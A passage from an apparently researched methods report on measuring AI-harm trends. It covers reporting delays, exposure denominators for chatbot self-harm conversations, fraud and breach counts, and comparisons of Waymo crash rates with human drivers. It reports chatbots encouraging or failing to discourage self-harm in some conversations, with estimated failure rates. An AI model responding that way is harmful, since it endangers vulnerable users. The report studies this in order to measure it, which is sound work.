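Comparing counts downloaded after different delays can also exaggerate a rise. In the invented database, suppose an analyst recorded the 2025 count at the end of 2025, when it was 180, and the 2026 count at the end of 2027, when it should be 450. The apparent rise would be 150%.

It is safest to take the counts for every year from the same download and then correct the recent years for delay. Using a single download also means that every year's count reflects the same merging of duplicates and reclassification of records. Anyone who publishes a count should give its download date so that others can tell which figures they can compare.

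### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that recent incidents are being reported as quickly as earlier ones were. Suppose the true number of incidents stays at 300 a year, but publicity about AI harms raises the share reported in the year they occur from 60% to 80%. At the end of the year, the database holds 240 of that year's incidents. Dividing by the old 60% gives an estimate of 400, a false increase of 33%.

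One response is to estimate delays from recent data only, as *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) does. This lets the estimate follow a change in reporting but leaves fewer incidents to learn from. In the German data, halving the history made the estimates about 8% worse, and doubling it made them about 6% better. Most AI incident series are much smaller than the German one, so using a short history would be even riskier.

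A lawsuit can bring many old harms into a database at once. In a reporting triangle, these records fall along one diagonal because they share a year of entry but come from many different years of harm. An analyst who treats them as ordinary late reports will overestimate the usual delay and make the next correction too large. An unusually full diagonal is a reason to look for a lawsuit, a news campaign or a search by editors, and to repeat the estimate without the records it added.

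Some harms become public only in court. If an insurer's algorithm wrongly refuses claims and nobody outside the company learns of it until documents emerge four years later, the database has no early reports to scale up, so the corrected count is still zero. Leaving the latest four years blank would be less misleading than reporting that zero.

This method cannot correct for incidents that are never reported. The 60% in the example is a share of the incidents that eventually reach the database, so 500 estimates how many 2026 incidents the database will hold once reports stop arriving. If the database eventually records 10% of all incidents, the true number is about 5,000. But if an audit at the end of 2026 found that the database held 6% of that year's incidents, the 6% would already account for late reports. Dividing 300 by 0.06 would give 5,000, and dividing by 0.6 as well would wrongly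 raise the estimate to more than 8,000.

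## Dividing by exposure: chatbots and self-harm

After correcting a count for missed incidents, an analyst divides it by exposure. For driverless cars, exposure is usually measured in miles driven. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent, and the choice of denominator can determine whether a harm appears to be rising or falling.

### Choosing a denominator

The table uses invented figures for one chatbot. A conversation counts as risky if the user raises suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and as harmful if the chatbot then encourages them or fails to discourage them.

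| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 10,000 | 15,000 | +50% |
| Users | 10 million | 12 million | +20% |
| All conversations | 400 million | 600 million | +50% |
| Risky conversations | 50,000 | 100,000 | +100% |
| Harmful conversations per million users | 1,000 | 1,250 | +25% |
| Harmful conversations per million conversations | 25 | 25 | none |
| Harmful conversations per 100 risky ones | 20 | 15 | −25% |

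All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. A health official who wants to know how much harm reaches the average user should divide by users, and would find that it has grown. Dividing by risky conversations is more useful to an engineer checking the safeguards, and shows that they work better than before. The rate per conversation is the least useful, because most conversations are about things like recipes and homework, where this harm has no opportunity to occur. That rate would fall if people used the chatbot for more homework, even though nobody would be safer.

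Dividing by the number of risky conversations can also hide harm. If a chatbot made lonely users more likely to think about suicide, it would create more risky conversations, and the share of those conversations that turned harmful could fall while users became worse off. An analyst who suspects this should divide by the number of users as well.

Time is another possible denominator. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenage users spend more than three hours at a stretch with the chatbot. If harm occurs mainly in very long conversations, the hours this small group spends are a better measure of exposure than the number of teenage users.

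For systems that inform decisions, the natural denominator is the number of decisions, but analysts often can't get it. Mengesha and colleagues needed a denominator for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition in the United States. Nobody keeps a full inventory of searches by state and local police, so they used the share of places whose police have the technology, which they put at 25% in 2023 and 27% in 2024. Over the same period, police searches on one commercial system doubled. Campaigners documented two wrongful arrests in each year, so the rate per police force barely changed, but the rate per search may have halved. Two cases a year are too few to conclude much from either result.

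### Asking a precise question

Mengesha and colleagues propose a standard form of question to make such choices explicit: among whom, given what exposure, how many harmful events happen in what period? They call it SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe, and based it on a formula that doctors use to frame clinical questions.

Their main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For each calendar year, they ask in what share of these conversations the chatbot encourages such thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them. The denominator is therefore the number of these conversations, and a bad response counts as harm whether or not the user is later injured.

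The comparison between 2024 and 2025 begins with the incident databases.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Matching OECD AIM entries | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| Individual cases among them | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

The other six AIID entries for 2025 are three composite stories and three reports of safety tests. Counting only individual cases reduces the apparent growth in both databases to a factor of three, but that growth starts from only one or two cases. The individual cases also mostly involve suicide or injury, which are much rarer than bad responses, so they are weak evidence of how many conversations were harmful.

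### The estimate step by step

No public source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues built an estimate from several partial ones:

1. **Start with ChatGPT's weekly users.** There were 140 million worldwide in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. For the months between, they assume steady growth.
2. **Keep the US users.** These make up about 18% of the total.
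3. **Add other chatbots.** ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms fell from about 75% to just over 60%, so they divide by that share.
4. **Estimate the risky conversations.** They multiply by 0.15%, the share of weekly users who have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).
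5. **Estimate the harmful ones.** They assume that the chatbot responded badly in 60% of risky conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
6. **Add up each year.**

The next table applies the first five steps to a week at the start of the period and a week at the end.

| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
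| ChatGPT users in the US | 25 million | 153 million |
| US users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Risky conversations | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations | 31,000 | 29,000 |

Over the full years, risky conversations tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, and harmful ones rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of risky conversations that turned harmful therefore fell from 60% to about 33%.

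On these assumptions, harmful conversations rose to roughly 145,000 a week in July 2025, then dropped sharply when GPT-5 replaced the older model. By December there were slightly fewer a week than in January 2024, even though the total for 2025 was much higher than for 2024. Someone who read only the yearly totals would conclude that the harm was still growing at the end of 2025, although the estimate implies that it had already shrunk. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

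### Testing the assumptions

The 0.15% looks like the weakest number in the calculation. OpenAI measured it once, in October 2025, among ChatGPT users worldwide, and Mengesha and colleagues apply it to every chatbot in the United States for two years. OpenAI calls it an initial estimate that may change materially, because small differences in how it detects rare conversations can greatly affect the result. The figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it probably misses many people who seek support less directly. It also counts users rather than conversations, and some users have several such conversations in a week.

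However, the 0.15% has no effect on the rate, because it appears in both the harm and the exposure:

harm per exposure = (users × 0.15% × share with a bad response) ÷ (users × 0.15%) = share with a bad response

If the true figure for 2024 had been 0.30%, there would have been 8 million risky conversations that year and 4.8 million harmful ones. Total harm would then have fallen between 2024 and 2025 instead of rising, but the rate would still have gone from 60% to 33%. The number of users also cancels out of the rate, except that it affects how much weight each month gets.

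The fall in the rate therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed quality of the responses. Two of the three assumed shares are close to the results of an OpenAI test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The August version of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's policies 77% of the time, and the October version 91%. The 60% assumed for earlier models is harder to trace, because OpenAI published some of its results only as graphs or relative changes and had no figures for models before GPT-4o, which was released in 2024.

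These shares are almost certainly too high for ordinary use. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. When it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI described such tests as close to a "worst case", typically very long conversations that already contain bad responses from older models. A response also fails the test if it falls short of OpenAI's policies in any way, even if it discourages suicide. If the real shares were a tenth of the assumed ones throughout, there would have been 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025 instead of 4 million, but the trend would be the same.

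The trend depends on how much the responses improved. OpenAI's two measurements of the change from August's GPT-5 to October's roughly agree, with bad responses falling by about 61% in the test and by an estimated 65% in real use. The evidence for the larger change, from GPT-4o to October's GPT-5, is less consistent. The assumed fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but clinicians who compared the two models' answers to 630 difficult conversations found a reduction of only 52%. If October's GPT-5 failed 8% of the time after a 52% reduction, then GPT-4o failed about 17% of the time rather than 60%.

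There is also doubt about other companies. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026, so nobody outside Google knows whether Gemini's responses improved when ChatGPT's did. The table shows the rate under different assumptions, with the number of users growing steadily during 2025.

| Assumption | Harmful share, 2024 | Harmful share, 2025 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
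| Original estimate | 60% | 33% | −44% |
| Only ChatGPT improved | 60% | 43% | −28% |
| GPT-4o failed 17% of the time | 17% | 14% | −15% |
| Both changes | 17% | 15% | −9% |

The rate falls in every row, but a 9% fall is too small to trust given how rough the inputs are. Chatbots plausibly handled these conversations better in 2025, and OpenAI's measurements support this for ChatGPT. The evidence that the rate nearly halved is much weaker.

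### How likely each trend is

Mengesha and colleagues sort their results into four trends, according to whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling:

- **Escalating:** harm per exposure is rising, and exposure is not falling.
- **Mitigating:** harm per exposure is not rising, but exposure is.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling, but harm per exposure is not.
- **Receding:** harm per exposure is falling, and exposure is not rising.

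They call the self-harm case "mitigating", which could mislead because they estimate that total harm rose. They give a 59% probability that harm per exposure fell while exposure rose, a 10% probability that both rose, and a 32% probability that the case is unclassifiable.

To get these, they give each estimate an uncertainty factor, set by judgement at 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. With a factor of 2, the 95% range for harmful conversations in 2025 is 2 million to 8 million. They then draw values at random from the ranges and calculate the trend each time. By their formulas, about 82% of draws show a falling rate, 14% a rising one, and the rest a change of less than about 5%, which they treat as flat.

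The published probabilities are lower because the method deliberately penalizes disagreement between the draws. It classifies only the difference between 82% and 14%, or about 69% after rounding, divides that between the two trends in proportion, and treats the rest as unclassifiable. The 32% labeled unclassifiable is therefore mostly a penalty. Given the stated uncertainty, the plain chance that the rate fell is 82%.

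The uncertainty factors affect the results more than the penalty does. With a harm factor of 3 instead of 2, the formulas give about 39% for mitigating, 12% for escalating and 49% for unclassifiable. The method also draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimates were calculated from the exposure estimates. An error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out, so drawing them independently adds some uncertainty that isn't there. But the independent draws don't account for the possibility that the tests exaggerated the improvement, which would shift the central estimate.

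### Newer figures

OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated the 0.15% figure. When OpenAI began letting users nominate a friend for ChatGPT to contact in a crisis, Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* still cited an older figure of more than a million people out of 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT had over 1 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. At 0.15%, that would be 1.5 million people a week, but the share may have changed.

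In August 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant passed 84.6% of its standard self-harm test, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant 93.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.4%. The share of bad responses fell by more than half from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores aren't comparable with the 91% from October 2025, so they don't show that GPT-5.3 was a step backwards. OpenAI changes its tests and graders over time and warns against comparing scores across its reports.

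The Youth AI Safety Institute's results are less encouraging. The institute ran the same set of more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than one in four of the mental health cases that called for it, and some protections had become worse. OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI explained that alerts to parents can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, but that delay would not explain missed referrals.

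Neither set of scores gives a rate for real use, because researchers chose the prompts and real users don't follow them. Repeating the same prompts is still a good way to detect a change in the product, because it holds exposure constant. To extend the estimate to 2026, an analyst would need OpenAI to remeasure the share of risky conversations and the share of bad responses in real traffic, using the same definitions as in 2025.

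### When to give no answer

Mengesha and colleagues have several rules for when to abstain. One is that they don't infer a trend from a database if either period has fewer than three full matches. The AIID had only two in 2024, so its rise from 2 to 12 can't support a trend, although they note that it points in the same direction as their estimate. OECD AIM meets the threshold with 8 and 77 entries but falls below it once they remove duplicates and composite stories.

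Three is a very low minimum. A database with three matches one year and six the next would pass, but if the expected number were the same in both years, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. Passing is therefore not evidence that a trend is real, and the rule is best used only to exclude databases with far too few matches to show a trend.

Mengesha and colleagues prefer to estimate harm and exposure by direct measurement, then by combining partial sources, then by asking experts for a range. They abstain if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates, so a precise count of harm does not help if nobody can estimate exposure. The researchers abstained on facial recognition because, although they could roughly estimate exposure, they could not infer the true number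 of wrongful arrests from the handful known.

Abstaining is different from finding no change. A regulator who reads "unclassifiable" should ask what data would settle the question and who holds them.

### Harm by attackers

Deliberate misuse is especially hard to turn into a rate. Chatbot companies have records of their users, but attackers don't announce their attempts, and victims rarely report the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues could classify voice-cloning fraud only by using a weak measure of exposure that did not count the people targeted, and they declined to classify two other cases of misuse.

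The first was investment scams that use deepfakes, meaning fake video, images or voices made with AI. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but about 62,000 involved a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Even the numerator is therefore uncertain by a factor of 14, before allowing for victims who never complain. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation.

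The trend depends on the denominator. About 249 million US adults use the internet, a number that has barely changed, so complaints per million users rose by about half. But security companies report very large increases in attempts, including a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts against call centres. If scam attempts against the public had grown as fast, complaints per attempt would have fallen by almost 90%. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that exposure grew faster than harm, but they had no reliable count of attempts and gave no classification.

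The second case was AI-enabled cyberattacks that led to data breaches at large financial firms. The telecoms company Verizon collects breach data from investigators, insurers and police. Its reports show breaches at large financial firms falling from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches involved firms of unknown size, and Verizon's contributors change from year to year, so the fall at large firms may not be real. Almost every incident recorded at a large firm was a successful breach (96% in the second year), almost certainly because failed attacks, which firms can deal with privately, are less likely to reach Verizon. The number of attacks is therefore unknown.

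Even a complete count of attacks would be a difficult denominator, because attackers decide how many to launch. Suppose better filters halve the chance that a scam message succeeds, but AI makes messages so cheap that scammers send four times as many. The number of victims doubles, even though the filters work better and harm per message halves.

For misuse, dividing by the number of people or organisations that could become victims is often more useful. Mengesha and colleagues consider this a weak denominator because it is almost constant and does not reflect how often anyone is attacked. The resulting rate still measures how much harm the population suffers, and an analyst can report it as such without claiming that attacks have become more or less likely to succeed.

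## Comparing crash rates at the same threshold: driverless cars

Driverless-car crashes are probably the best-measured harm that AI causes. US law requires companies to report them, and one of them, Waymo, also publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, so analysts can calculate its crash rate directly. Comparing that rate with the rate for human drivers is harder, because companies report contacts so slight that most people would never mention them to the police.

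### What companies must report

Since 2014, California's motor vehicle department has required companies that test driverless cars on public roads to report any collision that causes injury or property damage, however small. According to Abraham and colleagues, companies have ten days to report a collision and must also submit their test mileage every year.

The national rule is the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. The order, which dates from June 2021, covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies had to report any physical contact until 16 June 2025, when NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) raised the reporting threshold.

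| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, a tow-away, or harm to a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Much the same list |
| Minor crashes | Any physical contact or alleged damage | Damage above $1,000, or less if the driverless car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object |
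| Crashes that involve several companies | Each company reports | One report is usually enough |

The next table shows how the new cut-off changes a fleet's reported crashes when its driving stays the same. The figures are invented.

| Type of crash | Crashes a month | Reports under the old rule | Reports under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car taps the driverless car and does $400 of damage | 40 | 40 | 0 |
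| The driverless car scrapes a parked car and does $400 of damage | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Another car breaks a $5,000 sensor on the driverless car | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Another driver runs a red light, and airbags deploy | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 85 | 85 | 45 |

Reported crashes fall by 47%. The share in which the driverless car hit something, rather than being hit, rises from 12% to 22%, because the new rule exempts minor damage only when another vehicle hit the driverless car. Someone comparing the two periods could conclude that the cars had become safer overall but more likely to cause the crashes they had.

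The number of records can also fall because companies file fewer duplicates. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 1,692 records for 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. For example, Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had both reported each Cruise crash. NHTSA publishes the data from before and after the 2025 amendment in separate files. An analyst who joins them should first remove duplicates and apply the stricter cut-off to both periods.

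Mileage data are less complete than crash data. The federal order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and Waymo is the only large operator that volunteers it in useful detail. California collects test mileage, but its figures evidently leave out many miles, probably because the rule covers testing and not commercial service. In the figures that Abraham and colleagues compiled for December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly total for all companies never exceeded 1.05 million miles. Waymo alone averaged about 1.5 million driverless miles a month in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024.

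### Minor contacts and police reports

Statistics on human crashes come mostly from police reports. Drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause damage above a set amount, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and was $300 in Arizona during the IIHS study. Many don't report even those crashes, sometimes to keep their insurance premiums down. By contrast, Waymo estimates that 41% of the collisions it reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

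To measure how much this mismatch matters, Teoh and colleagues read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cars' expensive sensors and company names. They judged that only 159 crashes (22%) would have been reported, including doubtful cases.

Of the 736 crashes, 372 happened while Waymo's cars were driving without a human driver. That is 7.4 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate appears 83% higher. But only 64 of the 372 crashes would probably have been reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. At that same threshold, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

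The researchers' judgements are subjective, but Waymo's rate would still be lower than the human rate even if many of them were wrong. The two rates would be equal only if about 203 of Waymo's 372 crashes (55%) were serious enough to report, and the researchers counted 64 (17%). Of those 64, 39 were doubtful cases, and leaving them out would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human rate.

One of the study's own checks doesn't settle whether it overstated the driverless crash rate. Company reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes that the researchers judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that they did overstate the rate. However, those percentages work out to about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted. That total could itself be inflated, because people may call the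 police more readily about a robotaxi than about an ordinary car.

The results also differ by city, as this table of crashes per million miles shows.

| City | Waymo, all reportable crashes | Humans, all reported crashes | Difference | Waymo, injury crashes | Humans, injury crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 0.25 | 1.33 | −81% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 0.39 | 1.73 | −77% |
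| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | 0 | 1.42 | −100% |

Austin's figures mean little because Waymo had only two reportable crashes there. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain Waymo's smaller advantage in San Francisco, and the injury figures support this. Injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human-driver crashes around San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, so the San Francisco records probably miss many minor crashes. When the comparison includes only injury crashes, Waymo's advantage is nearly the same in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, although Waymo's injury rates are based on only 14 crashes.

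### Adjusting for crashes that people never report

Instead of removing minor driverless crashes, an analyst can raise the human rate to include the crashes that drivers never report. The usual source is a 2023 study for NHTSA by Blincoe and colleagues, which estimated that about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes in the United States go unreported to the police. The adjustment is:

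adjusted human rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − unreported share)

Suppose a driverless fleet has 1.0 injury crash per million miles, and police reports show 2.0 for human drivers. The fleet's rate looks 50% lower. If police records miss 32% of human injury crashes, the actual human rate is 2.0 ÷ 0.68 = 2.94, and the fleet's rate is 66% lower. If they miss 20%, the fleet's rate is 60% lower, and if they miss half, it is 75% lower.

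These estimates are uncertain. An NHTSA telephone survey completed in 2010, covering 2,299 crashes, estimated that about 30% of all crashes went unreported. A 1981 survey put the share at 47%, and Blincoe and colleagues put it at more than half. Waymo's safety page gives the unreported share of property-damage crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, which may be a misprint for 59.7%. Correcting for underreporting would multiply the human rate for such crashes by 2.5 using the first figure and by 3.3 using the second. The page's two figures for injury crashes, 32% and 31.9%, agree after rounding.

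The adjustment also assumes that the company reports every injury crash it has. That is plausible for cars covered in sensors, whose operators risk fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation of the order. Combining the adjustment with Teoh and colleagues' method would correct for unreported crashes twice, because their method already considers whether a person would have reported each crash.

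### Waymo's results over 271 million miles

Waymo's researchers have published several peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. One covered 7.1 million miles and found a police-reported crash rate 55% below human drivers' rate. A later study covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles.

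| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Adjustment for unreported human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 32% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | None |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% | None |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | None |

Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human benchmark for injuries would be 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

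Chance has little effect on the results for the two most common outcomes. Waymo had about 182 injury crashes and 80 with an airbag deployment in any vehicle. If we treat the human benchmarks as exact, the 95% ranges put Waymo's rates about 79% to 85% lower for injuries and 77% to 85% lower for airbags. The range for serious injuries is wider, at roughly 85% to 99% lower, because Waymo had only about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious and marks the case as unknown if it can't get one in time, so a few more confirmed cases could double the count.

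Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas, so this weighting usually raises the benchmark.

The benchmark also counts vehicles instead of crashes. Police recorded 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo's rate counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the matching human figure is 3.3. An analyst who used 1.9 would overstate the driverless cars' crash rate relative to humans by about 80%.

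### How much depends on San Francisco

The IIHS study can be used to check Waymo's human benchmarks. The table compares Waymo's figures for injury crashes per million miles, without the 32% adjustment, with the human rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the 32% adjustment | Human rate in the IIHS study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
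| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two sources' benchmarks are close for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 3.6 times as high as Teoh and colleagues'. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's figure reflects the denser streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's approach is closer to the right comparison, but its result depends heavily on how well its weighting captures the risk of those streets.

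San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that human drivers would be expected to have in Waymo's analysis. If we replace Waymo's San Francisco benchmark with the IIHS regional rate and keep the 32% adjustment for unreported crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes drops from 82% to about 71%. The regional rate is probably too low for the city's own streets, so 71% probably understates the reduction. The choice of location still changes the result more than the adjustment does.

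### Objections to the comparison

**The roads are not typical.** Analysts object that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Restricting the benchmark to the same areas and excluding freeways partly answers this objection. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but the benchmark doesn't account for time of day because human mileage figures are annual. Speed may also matter. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. The results therefore can't be assumed to hold for freeways, new cities or other companies.

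**Many of the cars are empty.** The Waymo car was empty in 31 of its 64 reportable crashes, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Teoh and colleagues found that 45% of crashes with occupied cars caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 19% for empty cars. If all 64 cars had been occupied and the 45% rate had applied to all of them, the study's 81% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 74%. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the car drives better, and extra traffic from empty cars could offset some of that benefit.

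**Waymo evaluated its own safety.** It publishes a list of the federal crash reports behind its figures, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. IIHS, which is separate from Waymo, found a similar reduction in injury crashes using a different method. But two of the three IIHS researchers had written a checklist for such studies with contributors to Waymo's own papers, and both analyses rely on mileage that only Waymo can verify. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage figures from every company. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the present system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

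**Fatal crashes are too rare to compare.** In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had about a one in three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. If Waymo had none over that distance, it would show only that its rate was probably at least 38% lower than the human rate. To get more crashes to count, Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, but the combined rate can't rule out a fault that rarely causes a crash and usually kills someone when it does.

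### Why airbag deployment is a sturdier outcome

Police officers and companies can both see whether an airbag deployed, but whether a scratch counts as a crash depends on who is looking, what a sensor costs and how the rules define damage. Every version of the federal order has required companies to report airbag deployments, so the June 2025 change doesn't affect the reporting of these crashes.

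The injury outcome is slightly less reliable. As the amended order is worded, a company need not report a crash in which another car hits the driverless one, causes no more than $1,000 of damage, and gives a passenger a sore neck that doesn't need hospital treatment. Waymo states that companies must report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, so it might report such crashes anyway.

Nobody has estimated how many human crashes with airbag deployments go unreported, and Waymo does not adjust for them. Any crashes missing from police records make the human rate too low, so this underreporting is more likely to make the 82% reduction too small than too large.

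Airbag deployments can also show whether the cars themselves have changed. Waymo had 34 crashes with a deployment in its first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. It had about 46 in the next 200 million, or 0.23 per million. A fall that large is very unlikely to be chance, and a changed reporting rule can't explain it, though the shift in Waymo's mix of cities as it expanded may explain part of it.

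Airbag crashes are less than half as common as injury crashes, so small fleets need longer to produce a useful result. Counting only airbag crashes also misses many injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, because a car can hurt them without setting off an airbag. Analysts should therefore report injuries to those groups separately, as Waymo does.

### Testing the AI Incident Database against California's reports

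Abraham and colleagues compared 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) with 793 of California's mandatory collision reports. Monthly counts from the two sources barely correlate. Even if each AIID incident matched a different report, the database would cover less than 10% of the 793 reports.

The researchers also used each source to sort months into phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. A method for finding abrupt changes detected three in the AIID series and five in California's, and only two coincided.

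Cruise suspended driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In California's records, Cruise's collisions then fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. AIID incidents, however, rose slightly in the six months after the suspension, which the researchers attribute to a surge in media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but someone relying on the AIID could not have told that most of a large fleet's crashes had stopped.

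The paper's exact statistics are doubtful because it describes January 2019 to February 2025 as 85 months, though it is 74, and gives California's lowest monthly count as zero in one place and at least one in another. The 75 incidents also include some unrelated to driverless cars, such as the Waze navigation app directing drivers towards wildfires.

The thresholds also differ. Most of California's reports probably describe minor contacts like those that Teoh and colleagues excluded, which no journalist would cover. A fairer test would compare the AIID with only the California collisions that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The AIID might follow those more closely.

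Dividing the AIID incident counts by mileage doesn't produce a reliable crash rate. The incidents came from several states, while the miles came only from California and apparently leave out much of Waymo's commercial service. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 incidents by 23.4 million California test miles to get 1.67 per million miles. The rate appeared to decline over time, but not by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.27).

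The researchers learned more from reading the AIID's entries than from counting them. From the reports alone, they identified Waymo's early testing in California, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This suggests that incident reports can show when and where a system came into use, even if their number is a poor measure of how often it fails. However, this was not a blind test, because the researchers already knew the history.

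Driverless cars should be a fairly easy case for a news-based database. A few identifiable companies run them, their crashes happen in public, and journalists are interested. Most other AI harms have none of these advantages, and there is no mandatory record to check the news count against. Even a small one, covering one product or one state, with a fixed threshold and a known amount of use, would allow the kind of comparison that exposed the problem here.

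## Testing a claim that AI harms are rising or falling

Most claims about trends in AI harm are based on two or three recorded counts, with no mandatory record to check them against. An analyst can still find out how much such a claim depends on changes in reporting.

### Six tests, in order

1. **Recount from one download.** Take every year's count from the same copy of the database, sort incidents by the date of harm, and correct the recent years for late reports.
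2. **Find the break-even change in reporting.** Divide the later count by the earlier one. If the answer is 1.5, a 50% increase in the reported share would explain the whole rise. Then repeat the calculation with an estimate of how much exposure grew.
3. **Hold the source and the definition fixed.** Relabel a random sample of records from each year using one definition. If the source depends on a few contributors or news outlets, keep only those active in both years.
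4. **Restrict the count to harms that nearly always get recorded,** such as deaths in public places. This leaves small numbers. If deaths rise from 10 to 16, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three.
5. **Look for a change at the date of the break.** A new form, editor or scanning tool can raise a count overnight.
6. **Compare the count with news attention.** If AI incidents and AI news in general grow at the same pace, extra coverage may explain the rise.

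Some claims can be rejected without any calculation because their earlier and later counts come from different sources. For example, OpenAI's six disclosed incidents and the tens of thousands under investigation at AI companies don't form a trend.

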